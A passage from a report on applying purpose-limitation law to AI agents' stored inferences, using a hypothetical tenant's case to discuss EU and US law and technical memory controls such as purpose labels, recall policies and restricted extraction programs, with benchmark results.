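| Context, especially the relationship with the person | Landlord and tenant, as before | Employer and applicant |
| Nature of the data | Finances are private, and health has extra protection | The same |
| Possible consequences | Dana could lose a home or pay a larger deposit | Dana could lose a job |
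| Safeguards, such as encryption | Depends on the company | Depends on the company |

The list isn't exhaustive, and the factors have no fixed weights. The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, explained the test in a 2022 case about Digi, a Hungarian internet provider that had copied customer data into a test database to fix a fault. The Court looked for a concrete, logical and sufficiently close link between the purposes, and asked whether customers could reasonably expect the new use. Fixing faults could meet the test because Digi needed working systems to serve its customers. Keeping the copy after the tests was a separate violation.

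Using the judgment in Dana's job application would almost certainly fail this test. Using Dana's payment record in the lease renewal would probably pass, but using the conclusion the agent drew from Dana's request for help is more doubtful, because the test depends on what tenants reasonably expect.

The FCRA's closed list gives clearer answers, but the GDPR's test can handle uses that no legislator thought of. The test is weak because a company can argue that almost any new purpose is linked to the original one, or announce both purposes from the start. The company still needs a legal basis for each purpose it announces, such as a legitimate interest that Dana's interests don't override.

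The company must also tell Dana about a new purpose before it begins the new use. Spain's data protection regulator, the AEPD, applies this duty to agents in *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (2026).

The rule refers to data that a company has "collected", and nobody collected the judgment about Dana. The most sensible reading is that the agent reused the rent and repair records to form the judgment, so the purposes for which the company collected those records also limit how it can use the judgment. Otherwise a company could avoid the rule by having software restate its records as conclusions.

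### Is a judgment personal data?

The Court of Justice first interpreted "personal data" narrowly. In *YS* (2014), people who had applied for residence permits in the Netherlands asked to see the internal memo behind each decision. The Court held that the memo's facts about the applicant were personal data but the official's legal analysis was not. The analysis concerned how the law applied to the case, and the applicant could not check its accuracy as they could a date of birth.

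The Court took a broader view in *Nowak* (2017), where a trainee accountant who had failed an exam wanted to see his script. It held that his answers and the examiner's comments were both personal data. Opinions and assessments count if their content, purpose or effect links them to a person. The inference "in financial trouble and unwell" is linked to Dana in all three ways, so Dana could ask the company for a copy. Under *YS*, the company might still be able to withhold general reasoning, such as a note on how the agent interprets tenancy law.

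Getting a judgment corrected is harder than getting to see it. In *Nowak* the Court said that a candidate can't use the right of correction to change wrong answers after the exam. The UK has kept its own version of the GDPR, and the UK regulator, the ICO, notes that UK law defines "inaccurate" as "incorrect or misleading as to any matter of fact". Dana could challenge a claim that the rent was late in May, but "probably unreliable" is an opinion, and the company could reply that it never presented that opinion as a fact.

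### Sensitive traits that nobody stated

The GDPR prohibits processing data about health, religion, sexual orientation and certain other subjects unless one of a short list of exceptions applies, such as explicit consent. In C-184/20 (2022), the head of a publicly funded Lithuanian body objected to a law under which officials' declarations of interests, including the names of spouses and partners, were published online. The EU Court of Justice held that publishing a partner's name can amount to processing data about sexual orientation, because readers can deduce the official's orientation from the name.

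The deduction doesn't have to be certain. In a 2024 case about an online pharmacy, the Court held that orders for non-prescription medicines are health data even though a customer may be buying them for someone else.

"Unwell" is therefore almost certainly health data, although the agent worked it out from calls about a boiler. The company would need one of the exceptions even to store the judgment, so storing it would probably be unlawful even if no one reused it. Some lawyers might treat the repair log itself as health data, because it allows the deduction, but that would make ordinary property management very difficult. A better limit would apply the stricter rules only once the company makes the deduction or can foresee that its agent will.

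The ICO takes a similar approach to agents, warning that they may infer sensitive information and use it in decisions even when the task doesn't call for it. It expects organizations to assess this risk in advance, and then either meet the stricter rules and tell people that the agent may make such inferences, or restrict its ability to make them.

### When a score counts as a decision

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects. The right has exceptions for contracts, laws and explicit consent, and under some of them a person can demand human review.

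The German credit agency SCHUFA argued that it only sold scores and the banks made the decisions. In *SCHUFA* (C-634/21, 2023), the Court of Justice held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the recipient "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, Article 22 of the GDPR would cover neither the agency, which didn't make the final decision, nor the bank, which didn't produce the score.

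A vendor whose agent scores applicants in the EU can be responsible for an automated decision even if an employer sends the rejection. This avoids much of the American dispute over whether Eightfold or its customers evaluate applicants. If the property company's own agent ranks Dana ninth and the recruiter always interviews the top five, Dana could argue that the ranking was the decision. Article 22 would not apply if the recruiter really reconsidered each applicant.

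A person affected by such a decision can also ask how it was made. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, 2025), a mobile phone company refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month after an automated credit assessment. The Court held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles that the credit agency had actually applied to her data. A mathematical formula would not be enough. The agency might instead explain how different data would have changed the result. If it claims a trade secret, a regulator or court must weigh that claim against her right to an explanation.

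An explanation of this kind, such as "without the rent history, you would have ranked third," could be decisive for Dana. An adverse action notice under the FCRA often doesn't have to explain this much. The company can give a truthful explanation only if it knows what influenced the ranking, and a language model's explanation of its own output may be wrong.

### Two proposals to close the remaining gaps

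Wachter and Mittelstadt (2019), in *A Right to Reasonable Inferences*, argue that European law protects the data people provide much better than the conclusions companies draw. Their proposal covers high-risk inferences, which invade privacy or damage a reputation, are hard to verify, and feed into important decisions. Before using one, a company would have to show:

- why the data are an acceptable basis for the inference;
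- why the inference is acceptable and relevant for the decision;
- that the data and methods are accurate and statistically reliable.

The person could then challenge an inference as unreasonable. The inference that Dana is unwell would be unreasonable, because late-night repair calls are poor evidence of illness. The inference about Dana's finances would have a better basis, but the company would struggle to show that it is relevant to hiring, because there is little evidence that credit history predicts job performance.

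Companies could object that these justifications would reveal trade secrets, though a regulator could examine them in confidence. Cost is a bigger problem, because an agent may make thousands of inferences a day. A company could justify each type of inference instead of each individual inference, but it would then have to stop the agent from making inferences of any other type.

A right to reasonable inferences also can't replace a purpose limit, because an inference that predicted something about employees could qualify as accurate and relevant. Dana would then have to argue that it was still unacceptable, and the proposal leaves the meaning of "acceptable" to a regulator or judge.

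Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier's *Updating Purpose Limitation for AI* is about trained models rather than individual judgments. In their example, a hospital uses patients' voice recordings to train a model that predicts psychiatric illness. An insurer then buys the model and runs it on applicants' calls. If the model contains no personal data, the GDPR does not restrict the sale. It does apply when the insurer scores a caller, but a caller who needs insurance may have little choice but to consent.

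One proposal would let developers train, use and transfer a model only for the purposes for which the training data were collected. Anyone who trains a model on a dataset would have to prove what those purposes were and keep to them, even if the data are anonymous. Developers whose models could have dangerous secondary uses would also have to register with a regulator.

Critics have long objected that purpose limits prevent discoveries, because the point of mining large datasets is to find things nobody was looking for. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier reply that their rule targets the finished model and where people use it. The rule might even help research, since patients could share recordings without fearing that an insurer would get the results.

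The reply is convincing for a hospital's model, which has a clear purpose, but not for the language models behind agents. Developers train language models on text that people wrote for many different reasons, so the rule, read literally, would prohibit most of these models. The rule also would not help Dana unless the company had trained a model on its tenants' records. The duty to trace data back to its original purpose is more useful here, because a company could apply it to each judgment in an agent's memory.

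### What regulators say about agents

European regulators agree that purpose limitation applies to agents, but much of their advice is general. The ICO stresses that an agent's autonomy doesn't reduce the responsibility of the organization using it. It warns that agents may reuse information collected for another purpose, or seek out new information without the person's knowledge. It advises organizations not to give an agent access to information just because it might be useful later. People the ICO consulted said that one wrong item in an agent's memory could affect many decisions.

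The AEPD's 71-page guide is more specific. Pliauškaitė, in *Notes from the IAPP Europe*, calls the AEPD the first European regulator to publish such elaborate guidance on agents. The guide distinguishes information that serves a whole organization from information relevant only to one processing activity, such as collecting rent, or to one case or user. It treats failing to separate these kinds of information in an agent's memory as a separate threat. For example, an agent should not be able to access a password that someone supplied for one purpose while it is working on another.

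The AEPD also points out that an agent's activity logs are a second memory. If one language model serves several departments, its logs may contain the requests and inferences of all of them. Keeping leasing and recruitment data separate in the agent's main memory would then achieve little if the recruitment agent could search the logs.

The Council of Europe, a human rights organization of 46 countries, is preparing guidance under its data protection treaty, Convention 108+. Its *Draft Guidelines on Privacy and Data Protection* (2026) acknowledge that purpose limitation is becoming harder to apply when connected systems keep combining data and drawing inferences from them. They list the reuse of data from one application in another as a risk. They also state that completing a risk assessment does not entitle a company to do whatever it likes, and that in some cases the right conclusion is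 not to start at all.

In July, the European Data Protection Board, which coordinates the EU's national regulators, opened its *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026) for consultation. The guidelines require companies to respect purpose limitation when they collect training data from the internet, but they don't cover what an agent remembers about a tenant.

Ireland's Data Protection Commission supervises many of the largest technology companies on behalf of the EU. Its *DPC statement on AI agents* (2026), published on December 4, reports that several of these companies had planned to train models on private messages that their agents could read, but promised not to after the regulator objected. Although the statement doesn't use the term, this is purpose limitation in practice, because people connect an agent to their email to get help with it, not to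 supply training data. The regulator was also concerned about the people who write to these users and don't know an agent is reading. It is still examining other issues with agents.

### The proposed changes to the GDPR

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed amending the GDPR as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. The proposal is not yet law. The member states agreed their position on October 21, 2026. Cornelißen (2026) reports in *Daten-Omnibus* that the European Parliament expects to settle its own in February 2027. Negotiations on a final text can begin only after that.

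Three of the changes could affect inferences:

- **Further use.** The Commission would amend the purpose rule itself, as Kennedys' *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package* notes. Research, archiving and statistics would count as compatible without the Article 6(4) test. This shouldn't allow the company to judge Dana, because under the GDPR statistical use excludes decisions about a particular person.
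- **Personal data.** The Commission wanted a narrower definition, under which data would not necessarily be personal just because someone could identify the individual. According to White, in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, the member states kept the existing one.
- **AI.** A new Article 88bis would confirm that companies can rely on legitimate interests, without asking for consent, when they develop or operate an AI system.

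The change on AI is the most controversial. The campaign group noyb argues in *AI* (2026) that it would let AI companies do almost anything with personal data, and that the safeguards in the text repeat existing duties. noyb is right that "operate" is broad, since it could include an agent reading Dana's file. But a legal basis and a compatible purpose are separate requirements. Article 88bis would give the company an argument for running the agent, but not for reusing a leasing judgment in hiring.

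A company might try to name "operating our AI agent" as its purpose, which would cover everything the agent does. The AEPD, Spain's data protection authority, has already rejected this, saying that using an agent "is not a purpose in itself".

### California and Colorado

California's Consumer Privacy Act expressly counts inferences as personal information if a business draws them to create a profile of someone's characteristics, behaviour, abilities or similar traits. In 2022 the state's attorney general concluded that a business must disclose such inferences to a person who asks, including those it generated itself, but need not reveal its algorithm.

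A California business may use personal information only as reasonably necessary and proportionate for the purpose it was collected for, or for another disclosed purpose that fits the context. Under the regulations, this depends on what the person would reasonably expect. Since 2023 the law has fully covered job applicants and employees, so Dana could argue that no tenant expects a repair call to affect a job application. But a small landlord may fall below the law's size thresholds.

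California also has new rules on automated decisions, which businesses must follow from January 1, 2027. They apply when software replaces or substantially replaces human judgment in decisions about jobs, housing, loans and certain other matters. The business must notify people beforehand, explain the logic and outcome if they ask, and usually let them opt out. An employer doesn't have to offer an opt-out if it uses the tool solely to assess how well applicants would do the job, and the tool works for that purpose without unlawful discrimination. It would be harder for an employer to claim this exception if the tool used an inference about late rent.

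A business can avoid these rules if a person who understands the software's output reviews it and has the authority to change the decision. The threshold for the rules to apply is probably higher than the one in *SCHUFA*, where heavy reliance on a score was enough.

Colorado's rules focus on sensitive data inferences, which indicate a person's race or ethnic origin, religious beliefs, health, sex life or sexual orientation, or citizenship. A business generally needs consent to make one. For people over 13 there is an exception, but only if:

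- the purpose would be obvious to a reasonable person;
- the business deletes the data and the inference within 24 hours of finishing;
- it shares neither with anyone else, including its affiliates;
- it uses them for no other purpose.

This is the closest US law comes to a purpose limit written for inferences, and an agent with persistent memory can't comply with it because the agent keeps what it infers. The property company would need Dana's consent to store the inference that Dana is unwell. Financial trouble is not on the list, so only Colorado's general rule against incompatible secondary use would apply to that inference.

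Colorado's law also excludes people acting as job applicants. The agent formed its judgment while Dana was a tenant, so Dana could still argue that the company broke the law by storing the judgment or passing it to the recruiter. If the agent had inferred the same thing from Dana's job application, the law would not have applied. In both states, people can't sue over violations themselves and must rely on public authorities to enforce these rules.

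### Fines for reusing information

Violating the GDPR's purpose rule can cost up to €20 million or 4% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. In practice, regulators often combine it with other violations or punish the reuse of information under a different rule:

| Case | What happened | Main rules at issue | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belgian mayor (2019) | Sent election messages to people who had emailed about a building matter | Purpose | €2,000 |
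| H&M, Germany (2020) | Used notes on employees' private lives in decisions about their jobs | Legal basis | €35.3 million |
| Digi, Hungary (2020) | Kept customer data in a test database | Purpose, storage, security | About €248,000 |
| RATP, France (2021) | Counted strike days in files used for promotions | Data minimization, storage, security | €400,000 |
| Clearview AI, Italy (2022) | Built a face recognition service from photos on the internet | Purpose and many others | €20 million |
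| Healthline, California (2025) | Shared the titles of articles people had read, which could suggest a diagnosis, with advertisers | Purpose, opt-outs, contracts | $1.55 million |

The mayor's €2,000 penalty is the only one here for a purpose violation alone, so the larger sums don't show what such a violation costs. The Healthline case is the most relevant to inferences, because an article for people newly diagnosed with a disease reveals something about a particular reader only when someone links the two.

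H&M's conduct was the closest to Dana's case. Managers at a service centre in Nuremberg talked to employees returning from holiday or sick leave and recorded their symptoms and diagnoses. They also noted family problems and religious beliefs they had heard about in casual conversation. Up to 50 managers could read the notes, and the company used them alongside performance reviews to build profiles for employment decisions. This had been going on since at least 2014 and came to light in 2019 only because a configuration error made the notes visible across the company for a few hours.

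## How can purpose limits be built into an agent's memory?

A company can attach a list of permitted purposes to every item in an agent's memory, and have ordinary software check the list before the item reaches the language model. An inference can be used only for purposes that all its sources permit. This would keep the stored judgment about Dana out of the job application, but the agent could still reach the same conclusion from data permitted for hiring.

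Researchers have tested several designs close to this one. The best cut leaks by half or more, but often made the agent somewhat less useful.

### Labels that state a purpose

Purpose-based access control, which Byun, Bertino and Li proposed for databases in 2005, adds a check on why someone wants a record to the usual check on who they are. Each piece of data has a label listing its intended purposes, each request must include a purpose, and the database releases the data only if the label allows that purpose. Purposes form a tree, so permission for a general purpose covers the narrower ones beneath it. A label can also prohibit a purpose, and a prohibition overrides a permission.

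In the property company's tree, "managing the tenancy" might sit above "rent account", "repairs" and "lease renewal", with "recruitment" on a separate branch. If the company labels Dana's payment request "managing the tenancy", its agent can use the request for all three narrower purposes. Someone still has to choose how broad a label should be, and the label records that choice.

Programmers usually write database queries in advance, so a company can review the purpose of each one, but an agent writes its own requests as it works. If the agent also declares its own purpose, it may declare the wrong one, so the declaration should come from outside the model, for example from the form a recruiter used to start the task.

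In *From Rights to Runtime*, Navaie adapts the idea to agents by giving each memory item a purpose and an expiry date. Software in front of the agent's tools then blocks any transfer unless a rule allows it. In one example, a travel assistant stores details for 30 days under the purpose "trip planning". When it contacts a hotel, the software passes on the city and dates but removes the passport number.

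Navaie's article is an opinion piece and reports no tests. Its checkpoint applies where data leaves the system, but the judgment about Dana stays inside the company, so the company would need another checkpoint where the agent reads its memory. Navaie acknowledges that such checks slow every call, and that a faulty one either blocks legitimate work or misses violations.

### What an inference inherits

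Let P(x) be the set of purposes for which the company may use item x. If the agent derives a judgment d from sources s₁ to sₙ, the rule is

P(d) = P(s₁) ∩ P(s₂) ∩ … ∩ P(sₙ)

where ∩ keeps only the purposes that appear in every set. A task may read the judgment only if the task's purpose is in P(d). For Dana, this gives:

| Item | Permitted purposes |
|---|---|
| Chat about the payment plan | rent account, lease renewal |
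| Maintenance log | repairs, lease renewal |
| "In financial trouble and unwell" | lease renewal |

When a recruiter starts the hiring task, the recall policy (the rule the software applies when the agent reads its memory) compares "hiring" with each label. None match, so the agent retrieves none of the three items for the task.

Combining the two sources' lists instead would let the agent use the judgment for repairs. The agent could then read about Dana's finances when its task was only to schedule a plumber. Because the judgment reveals something about the payment chat, using the judgment for repairs would amount to using the chat for repairs.

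The rule can cover answers as well as stored items. If, because of the judgment, the leasing agent tells the recruitment agent not to interview Dana, that answer inherits the label {lease renewal}, so the software should block it. It is hard to know which parts of a prompt influenced a language model's answer, so the safest assumption is that all of them did.

*Audience-Bound Persistent Memory* (Liu, 2026) applies the same rule to audiences instead of purposes. Only people who could see every source may see what the agent derives from those sources. The approach builds on 1970s models of secure information flow.

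The rule sets an upper limit, and some uses within it may still be wrong. A landlord has no good reason to consider Dana's health, but the rule lets the lease renewal task read that Dana is "unwell" because both sources allow lease renewal. The software checks labels without examining the content of the judgment. To prevent this, the company would have to store the financial and health judgments separately and give the health judgment a narrower label, or not store the health judgment at all.

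### Labels that shrink or disappear

Each additional source can remove purposes from an inference's label but never add any. If the agent also draws on a message labelled {parking}, the combined judgment has no permitted purposes left, and no task can use it. Suppose each source has an independent 70% chance of allowing a particular purpose. A summary of five sources then has a 17% chance (0.7⁵) of keeping that purpose, and a summary of ten has a 3% chance. The purposes allowed by records about one tenancy would overlap more than this, but a summary of a whole year may draw on dozens of records.

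A memory full of unusable items protects people, but it also tempts staff to label everything broadly. Liu offers two better options:

- The system can keep a separate item for each audience instead of merging them.
- An authorized person can grant access to one particular item. The grant doesn't extend to anything the agent later derives from that item.

A grant could let a tenant show the recruiter a good payment record without also releasing the agent's later judgments about it. Intersecting the labels by itself withholds much less information than blocking everything with mixed sources. In a small comparison by Liu, derived items stayed available in all eight cases under intersection and in none when everything with mixed sources was blocked.

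Labels can also disappear in normal operation, when software rewrites memories. If the agent condenses several conversations into "Dana was reliable until spring but is now struggling" and keeps no link to them, the system can't calculate a label for the summary. *Authorization Before Context* (Liu, 2026) describes a memory system that builds a summary of each person or thing it has information about. A summary may combine conversations with different audiences, and it doesn't record where each statement came from, so the system shows these summaries only to the agent's owner.

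Purpose labels need the same default, so an item without a label should have no permitted purposes. The company would lose some useful summaries, which gives it a reason to preserve the links to their sources.

### Sorting memories by subject

A simpler approach leaves every memory in the prompt but groups them under headings. *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* used a language model to sort memories into eleven domains, including health, finance, housing and employment. In the most successful version, the model could also add its own domains, such as family.

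On PersistBench, this version reduced cross-domain leakage by an average of 8.8 percentage points across seven models. It also slightly reduced failures on questions that need memory, from 23.3% to 20.7%. Selecting only memories that resembled the question reduced leakage much more, from 56.2% to 24.4%, but raised failures on questions that need memory to 71.3%.

A model can ignore headings. Qwen3 235B still failed 66.5% of the leakage questions with them, compared with 80% without them. Sorting also works poorly when a memory belongs to several domains, such as "in financial trouble and unwell".

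More importantly, information on the same subject can be supplied for different purposes. Dana's payment request and a landlord's reference that Dana attached to the job application might both go under "housing", but of the two, Dana supplied only the reference for use in hiring.

### Keeping memories out of the prompt

Liu and Ding (2026), in *What to Admit and How to Present*, separate choosing which memories enter the prompt from choosing how to arrange them. In their system, a language model first reads the request together with all the memories found by a search. The model describes each memory's characteristics, such as whether it is a preference or an unverified claim, and whom it concerns. Fixed code then selects which to admit, and the model that writes the answer receives only those memories.

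One version splits memories into parts before evaluating them. For example, it divides "I prefer brand A because its battery lasts longest" into a preference and a factual claim, so it can admit one without the other. A property company could use this step to separate details about Dana's finances from details about Dana's health.

With this version, leakage on PersistBench fell from 44.0% to 14.5% for Qwen3.7-Max and from 37.0% to 22.5% for Kimi K2.6, but it did not fall for GPT-OSS-120B. Two ways of arranging the admitted memories did not produce reliably different results. Grouping memories by domain without removing any did not significantly improve results for the one model Liu and Ding tested this way. The structured memory study found stronger support for headings.

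Liu and Ding also tested the effect of removing memories by itself. They first kept all the memories in the prompt, with notes on how each might influence the answer, and the model failed 42.5% of the leakage questions. When they removed the low-scoring memories and changed nothing else, the failure rate dropped to 25.0%.

On a second benchmark, removal increased how often the system ignored a preference it should have used, from 14.7% to 20.0% of answers. The system also missed the targets that Liu and Ding had set in advance for reducing failures and preserving useful personalization.

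It also did poorly at deciding permissions that depend on the situation, as a purpose limit requires. In a separate test, the examining model classed 56% of the memories it should have restricted as ordinary context and denied only 8%. If someone labeled each memory when it was stored, the model would not have to work out the permission each time.

### What a recall policy achieves

*HEAMS* (Goel, Lavoie and colleagues, 2026), from Mozilla and the Quebec research institute Mila, is the broadest test of memory controls. It compares memory systems on usefulness, cost, privacy, security and users' control. Its privacy test has 729 tasks in which an agent writes an email or chat message for a particular recipient. The agent's memory contains 2,110 details that it may share in these tasks and 1,914 that it should withhold.

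The agent ran on GPT-5.6 Luna with several memory systems, including MilaMem, a prototype that stores each input as written instead of condensing it. Goel and colleagues tested MilaMem with and without a recall policy. Under the policy, a language model checked every retrieved memory and let sensitive information through only if the task clearly needed it.

| Memory system | Forbidden details leaked | Allowed details included | Helpful messages | Helpful messages with no leak |
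|---|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 1.2% | 26.5% | 33.9% | 33.2% |
| All memories in the prompt | 50.8% | 96.5% | 94.7% | 29.1% |
| Mem0 | 50.2% | 84.6% | 76.7% | 22.8% |
| Letta | 45.5% | 78.3% | 76.3% | 23.2% |
| HippoRAG 2 | 53.3% | 96.1% | 94.8% | 26.8% |
| MilaMem | 35.3% | 63.1% | 74.9% | 30.9% |
| MilaMem with recall policy | 16.7% | 57.5% | 70.1% | 46.0% |

MilaMem alone leaked less than the prompt containing every memory, but it also passed on much less of the information the messages could properly include. The recall policy was more selective, cutting leaked details by 53% and allowed details by only 9%.

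Without a policy, every memory system produced fewer helpful, leak-free messages than an agent with no memory. With the policy, MilaMem did better than the agent without memory, but 32% of MilaMem's messages still revealed at least one forbidden detail. That failure rate would be serious in a company that sends thousands of messages.

These results support checking memories before the agent sees them, but the experiments didn't test purpose labels. Although the software around MilaMem can apply fixed rules to an item's labels, the experiments used only written policies that a language model interpreted. The policy also came from the researchers. Goel and colleagues note that their benchmark does not yet test whether a system follows a user's own recall policy. The benchmark also doesn't cover memory that an organization holds about other people, such as the property company's memory of its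 tenants. A language model produced the scores, and the team did not check its judgments against human ones.

### Limiting what a task leaves behind

A company can also act earlier by preventing an agent from storing more than its task requires. *Purpose IR* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the evidence an agent may examine from the results it may keep. If a user asks whether they have a meeting reminder, the agent may need to read a notification containing a name, an address and a phone number, but it needs to keep only "yes" or "no".

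Their system turns the user's request into a small formal program before the agent's results reach its memory:

1. A small language model reads the request, but none of the data, and proposes what information the task needs.
2. Fixed code turns the proposal into a program and rejects it if it breaks the rules, for example by referring to data that it hasn't declared.
3. The first steps of the program extract specific values from the data. Later steps can use those values but can't go back to the original text.
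4. Only the outputs that the program declares can enter memory. If the evidence is ambiguous, the program leaves the result blank.

The system has a property that Chen and colleagues call purpose noninterference. For a given program P, two sets of data O₁ and O₂ are equivalent if they give the same values in every extraction step that affects the output. Equivalent data must then leave the same facts in memory:

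O₁ ≡ₚ O₂ ⇒ facts kept from O₁ = facts kept from O₂

Suppose Dana asks to pay in three instalments because of late wages, and another tenant asks for the same plan because of an illness. If the program extracts only the amounts and dates, the agent must store the same facts about both plans and can't record that either tenant is unwell.

Chen and colleagues tested Purpose IR on 1,200 cases in three kinds of agent software. It kept unauthorized information out of memory in 99.6% of cases, and in 83.3% it also preserved the required result. The best competing method with similar privacy did both in 55.8%. When the researchers ran the same programs without the restriction on what could enter memory, unauthorized information stayed out in only 34.9% of cases, so the restriction accounts for most of the protection.

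The guarantee applies to the program, which may not match what the user meant. On 300 more complex requests, the small language model led to a correct program 194 times, and a much larger one did so 288 times. A broad request is a bigger problem for Dana. If an employee tells the agent to "assess this tenant's situation", the judgment is the requested result, and the system would rightly let the agent keep it, though the judgment would still need a purpose label.

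### Limiting what a task can reach

Even if memory hides the judgment, the recruitment agent might look up Dana's rent account with a database tool. *Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) restricts tools with a short-lived certificate based on the user's request. The certificate lists the kinds of action the request justifies, the records covered, the largest effect allowed and its expiry time.

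The certificate can only reduce the agent's existing permissions:

permissions for this request ⪯ the agent's standing permissions

where ⪯ means "no broader than". The software hides tools that the request doesn't justify, then checks the details of every call the agent makes. Someone who asks for a summary of this month's records gets an agent that can read those records but can't export them. Text in an attachment or in the agent's memory can't add permissions, because the certificate comes only from the user's own message and trusted details about it.

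If a recruiter asks the agent to rank applicants, the certificate could allow it to read the applications and nothing else. The agent could then no longer use Dana's address to find the rent account. Zhu and Wang note that purpose-based access control doesn't hide tools this way, so certificates could complement purpose labels.

In end-to-end runs with real models, the system carried out no unsafe actions, but it accepted them as drafts awaiting further approval at rates of 9% to 27%. A stricter version eliminated these drafts but made the agent considerably less useful. Zhu and Wang conclude that the main difficulty is writing precise certificates. For example, a certificate worded "read records about the applicants" would still let the agent open Dana's rent account.

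### Limiting who sees a memory

Liu's system labels each memory with the people who were present when the agent recorded it. The agent can use the memory in a later conversation only if

V ⊆ A

where V is everyone in the current conversation and A is the memory's audience. For example, the agent can use something it learned in a group chat with Alice and Bob when it talks to Bob alone. It can't use something it learned from Alice alone. If the software can't establish who is present, the agent gets only public information.

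In Liu's first test, the agent's prompt contained no forbidden memory in any of 79 invented scenarios. In the larger study, which used 10,000 generated conversation histories, Liu's two versions assembled 200,000 prompts, and none contained a forbidden memory. Ordinary search put at least one forbidden memory in 82% of its prompts. The design guarantees a result of zero if the labels and identities are correct, so the result shows that the software applied the rule properly.

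More surprisingly, the restriction helped the agent find useful memories. Liu's system retrieved 97% of the relevant memories that the people present were entitled to see, compared with 67% for ordinary search. Ordinary search retrieved five memories at a time, often including facts about other people in place of relevant ones. A purpose check might help in a similar way if it removed forbidden items before the search ranked the rest.

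Restricting memories by audience is still a poor substitute for restricting them by purpose. A manager at the property company who handled both leases and recruitment would belong to the right audience in both roles. Liu's rule also gives the agent's owner access to everything, so if the company counts as the owner, the rule wouldn't limit its use of the judgment about Dana. To adapt the rule, the company would check the purposes of the current task instead of who is present, and withhold restricted memories from any task with no established purpose.

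### Training the model to withhold information

Training changes the model instead of the software around it. *It Takes Two* (2026) presents SELFCI, a method in which a model learns from two versions of itself. The model first explains why each detail in a practice task should or shouldn't go into the answer. One version then receives the reasons for including details, and the other receives the reasons for leaving details out. Training moves the model towards both by minimizing

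λ · KL(π ‖ π_include) + (1 − λ) · KL(π ‖ π_withhold)

Here π is the model being trained, KL measures how far its word probabilities are from those of each version, and λ, normally 0.5, sets the balance between the two versions. This favours words that are reasonably likely under both versions. If one version gives a word a probability of 64% and the other gives it 1%, the combined score is √(0.64 × 0.01), or 0.08. A word to which both give 25% scores higher, at 0.25, although its average probability is lower.

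The researchers tested a small model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, on CIMemories. After 48 tasks, the untrained model had disclosed about 26% of the details it should have withheld in at least one task. A version trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers with a single score, had disclosed about 21%. The SELFCI version stayed below 5%.

The improvement was smaller on less familiar tasks, with leakage on PrivacyLens falling only from 56.6% to 47.1%. The researchers also examined only final responses, leaving tool calls and memory updates for later work. A model that has learned not to mention Dana's finances may still rank Dana lower because of them. Later fine-tuning could also weaken what the model has learned, and a company can't inspect trained behavior as easily as a label. Training is therefore better as a second safeguard than as the purpose limit itself.

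### What commercial assistants offer

OpenAI added project-only memory to ChatGPT in 2025. Chats in a project with this setting can draw on one another but not on memories from outside the project. Anthropic's Claude also keeps a separate memory for each project. In both products, users can view and delete saved memories, switch memory off, or start a chat that isn't saved to memory. They can also opt out of having their chats used for training.

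A separate project is the closest of these controls to a purpose limit. It works if the user creates one project for leasing and another for recruitment, and doesn't enter the same information in both. Nothing separates purposes inside a project, so if a manager uses one project called "Dana" for everything, the setting provides no protection. Dana can't change that, because these controls belong to the person using the assistant.

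Deleting facts from an agent's memory can be unreliable. HEAMS tested whether agents stopped revealing a fact after a user asked them in ordinary language to forget it. MilaMem succeeded in 47% of cases, Letta in 19%, and the other systems in none. MilaMem hides a deleted item from searches but keeps it in a separate log. These figures come from research setups, not ChatGPT or Claude, and some of the systems had no way to act on such a request.

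Corrections matter even more for inferences, but the systems handled them worse. Goel and colleagues changed one fact and then asked about others that depended on it. No system gave only the updated answer in more than 3.7% of cases. If Dana proved that an employer had paid wages late, the agent might correct its record of the wages and still describe Dana as in financial trouble. To prevent this, the software needs the same links between judgments and sources that purpose labels require.

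Opting out by subject worked better. With a policy such as "Do not retain the user's health information", MilaMem later recalled at most 15.6% of the forbidden facts and still recalled 84.5% of the permitted ones.

### Why the judgment can come back

Suppose the company labels everything correctly, and the hiring task can't read the judgment, the payment chat or the maintenance log. The agent can still conclude that Dana is in financial trouble from a gap in Dana's employment history and a question to the recruiter about wage advances. Both items carry the label {hiring}, so the derivation rule gives

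P(new judgment) = {hiring} ∩ {hiring} = {hiring}

The agent may now use for hiring the same words that it couldn't read a moment earlier. The software has worked correctly, because a purpose label depends on where a judgment came from and not on what it says. The other methods leave similar openings:

| Method | How the agent can form the judgment again |
|---|---|
| Headings or removal from the prompt | It uses the application, which belongs in the prompt |
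| Limits on what a task leaves behind | It forms the judgment during the hiring task and never stores it |
| Certificates for tools | It reads only the records that the certificate allows |
| Audience labels | It uses what Dana told the recruiter |
| Training on disclosure | It acts on the judgment without mentioning it |
| Project-only memory or deletion | It uses new material inside the recruitment project |

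The company could forbid the agent from considering any applicant's finances in hiring, whether it was given the information or inferred it. This follows Nissenbaum's view that a limit on what a company may know also applies to what it can work out. To help enforce the ban, a filter could remove sentences about money from the agent's notes, but it can't detect a judgment that the agent never writes down.

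Giving the agent less information is more reliable. The company could extract each applicant's qualifications, experience and availability, and let the agent rank applicants on those fields alone. Purpose IR enforces this separation, since its later steps can't return to the original text. But its programs only extract, count and combine values, leaving open-ended reasoning such as ranking to other software. Dates of employment would still reveal the gap, so the company would have to replace them with total years of experience. Each such change makes it harder for the agent to repeat the inference, but it also removes information that might have helped an applicant, such as a good explanation for the gap.

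## What would a permissible-purpose rule for AI agents require, and how could compliance be checked?

A permissible-purpose rule for AI agents would have to cover a company's own judgments about people. Software outside the agent would have to enforce the rule each time the agent reads its memory. An auditor could check compliance by running the same decision with and without a stored judgment and comparing the outcomes, though detecting a small effect takes hundreds or thousands of cases. The auditor would need a separate test to catch an agent that forms the judgment again from other information.

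The core of the rule could be one sentence:

> An organization may use a judgment about a person to decide on that person's credit, insurance, housing, job or public benefits only if it gathered every source of the judgment for purposes that include the decision. The person must also have asked for the decision or already have a contract that the decision concerns.

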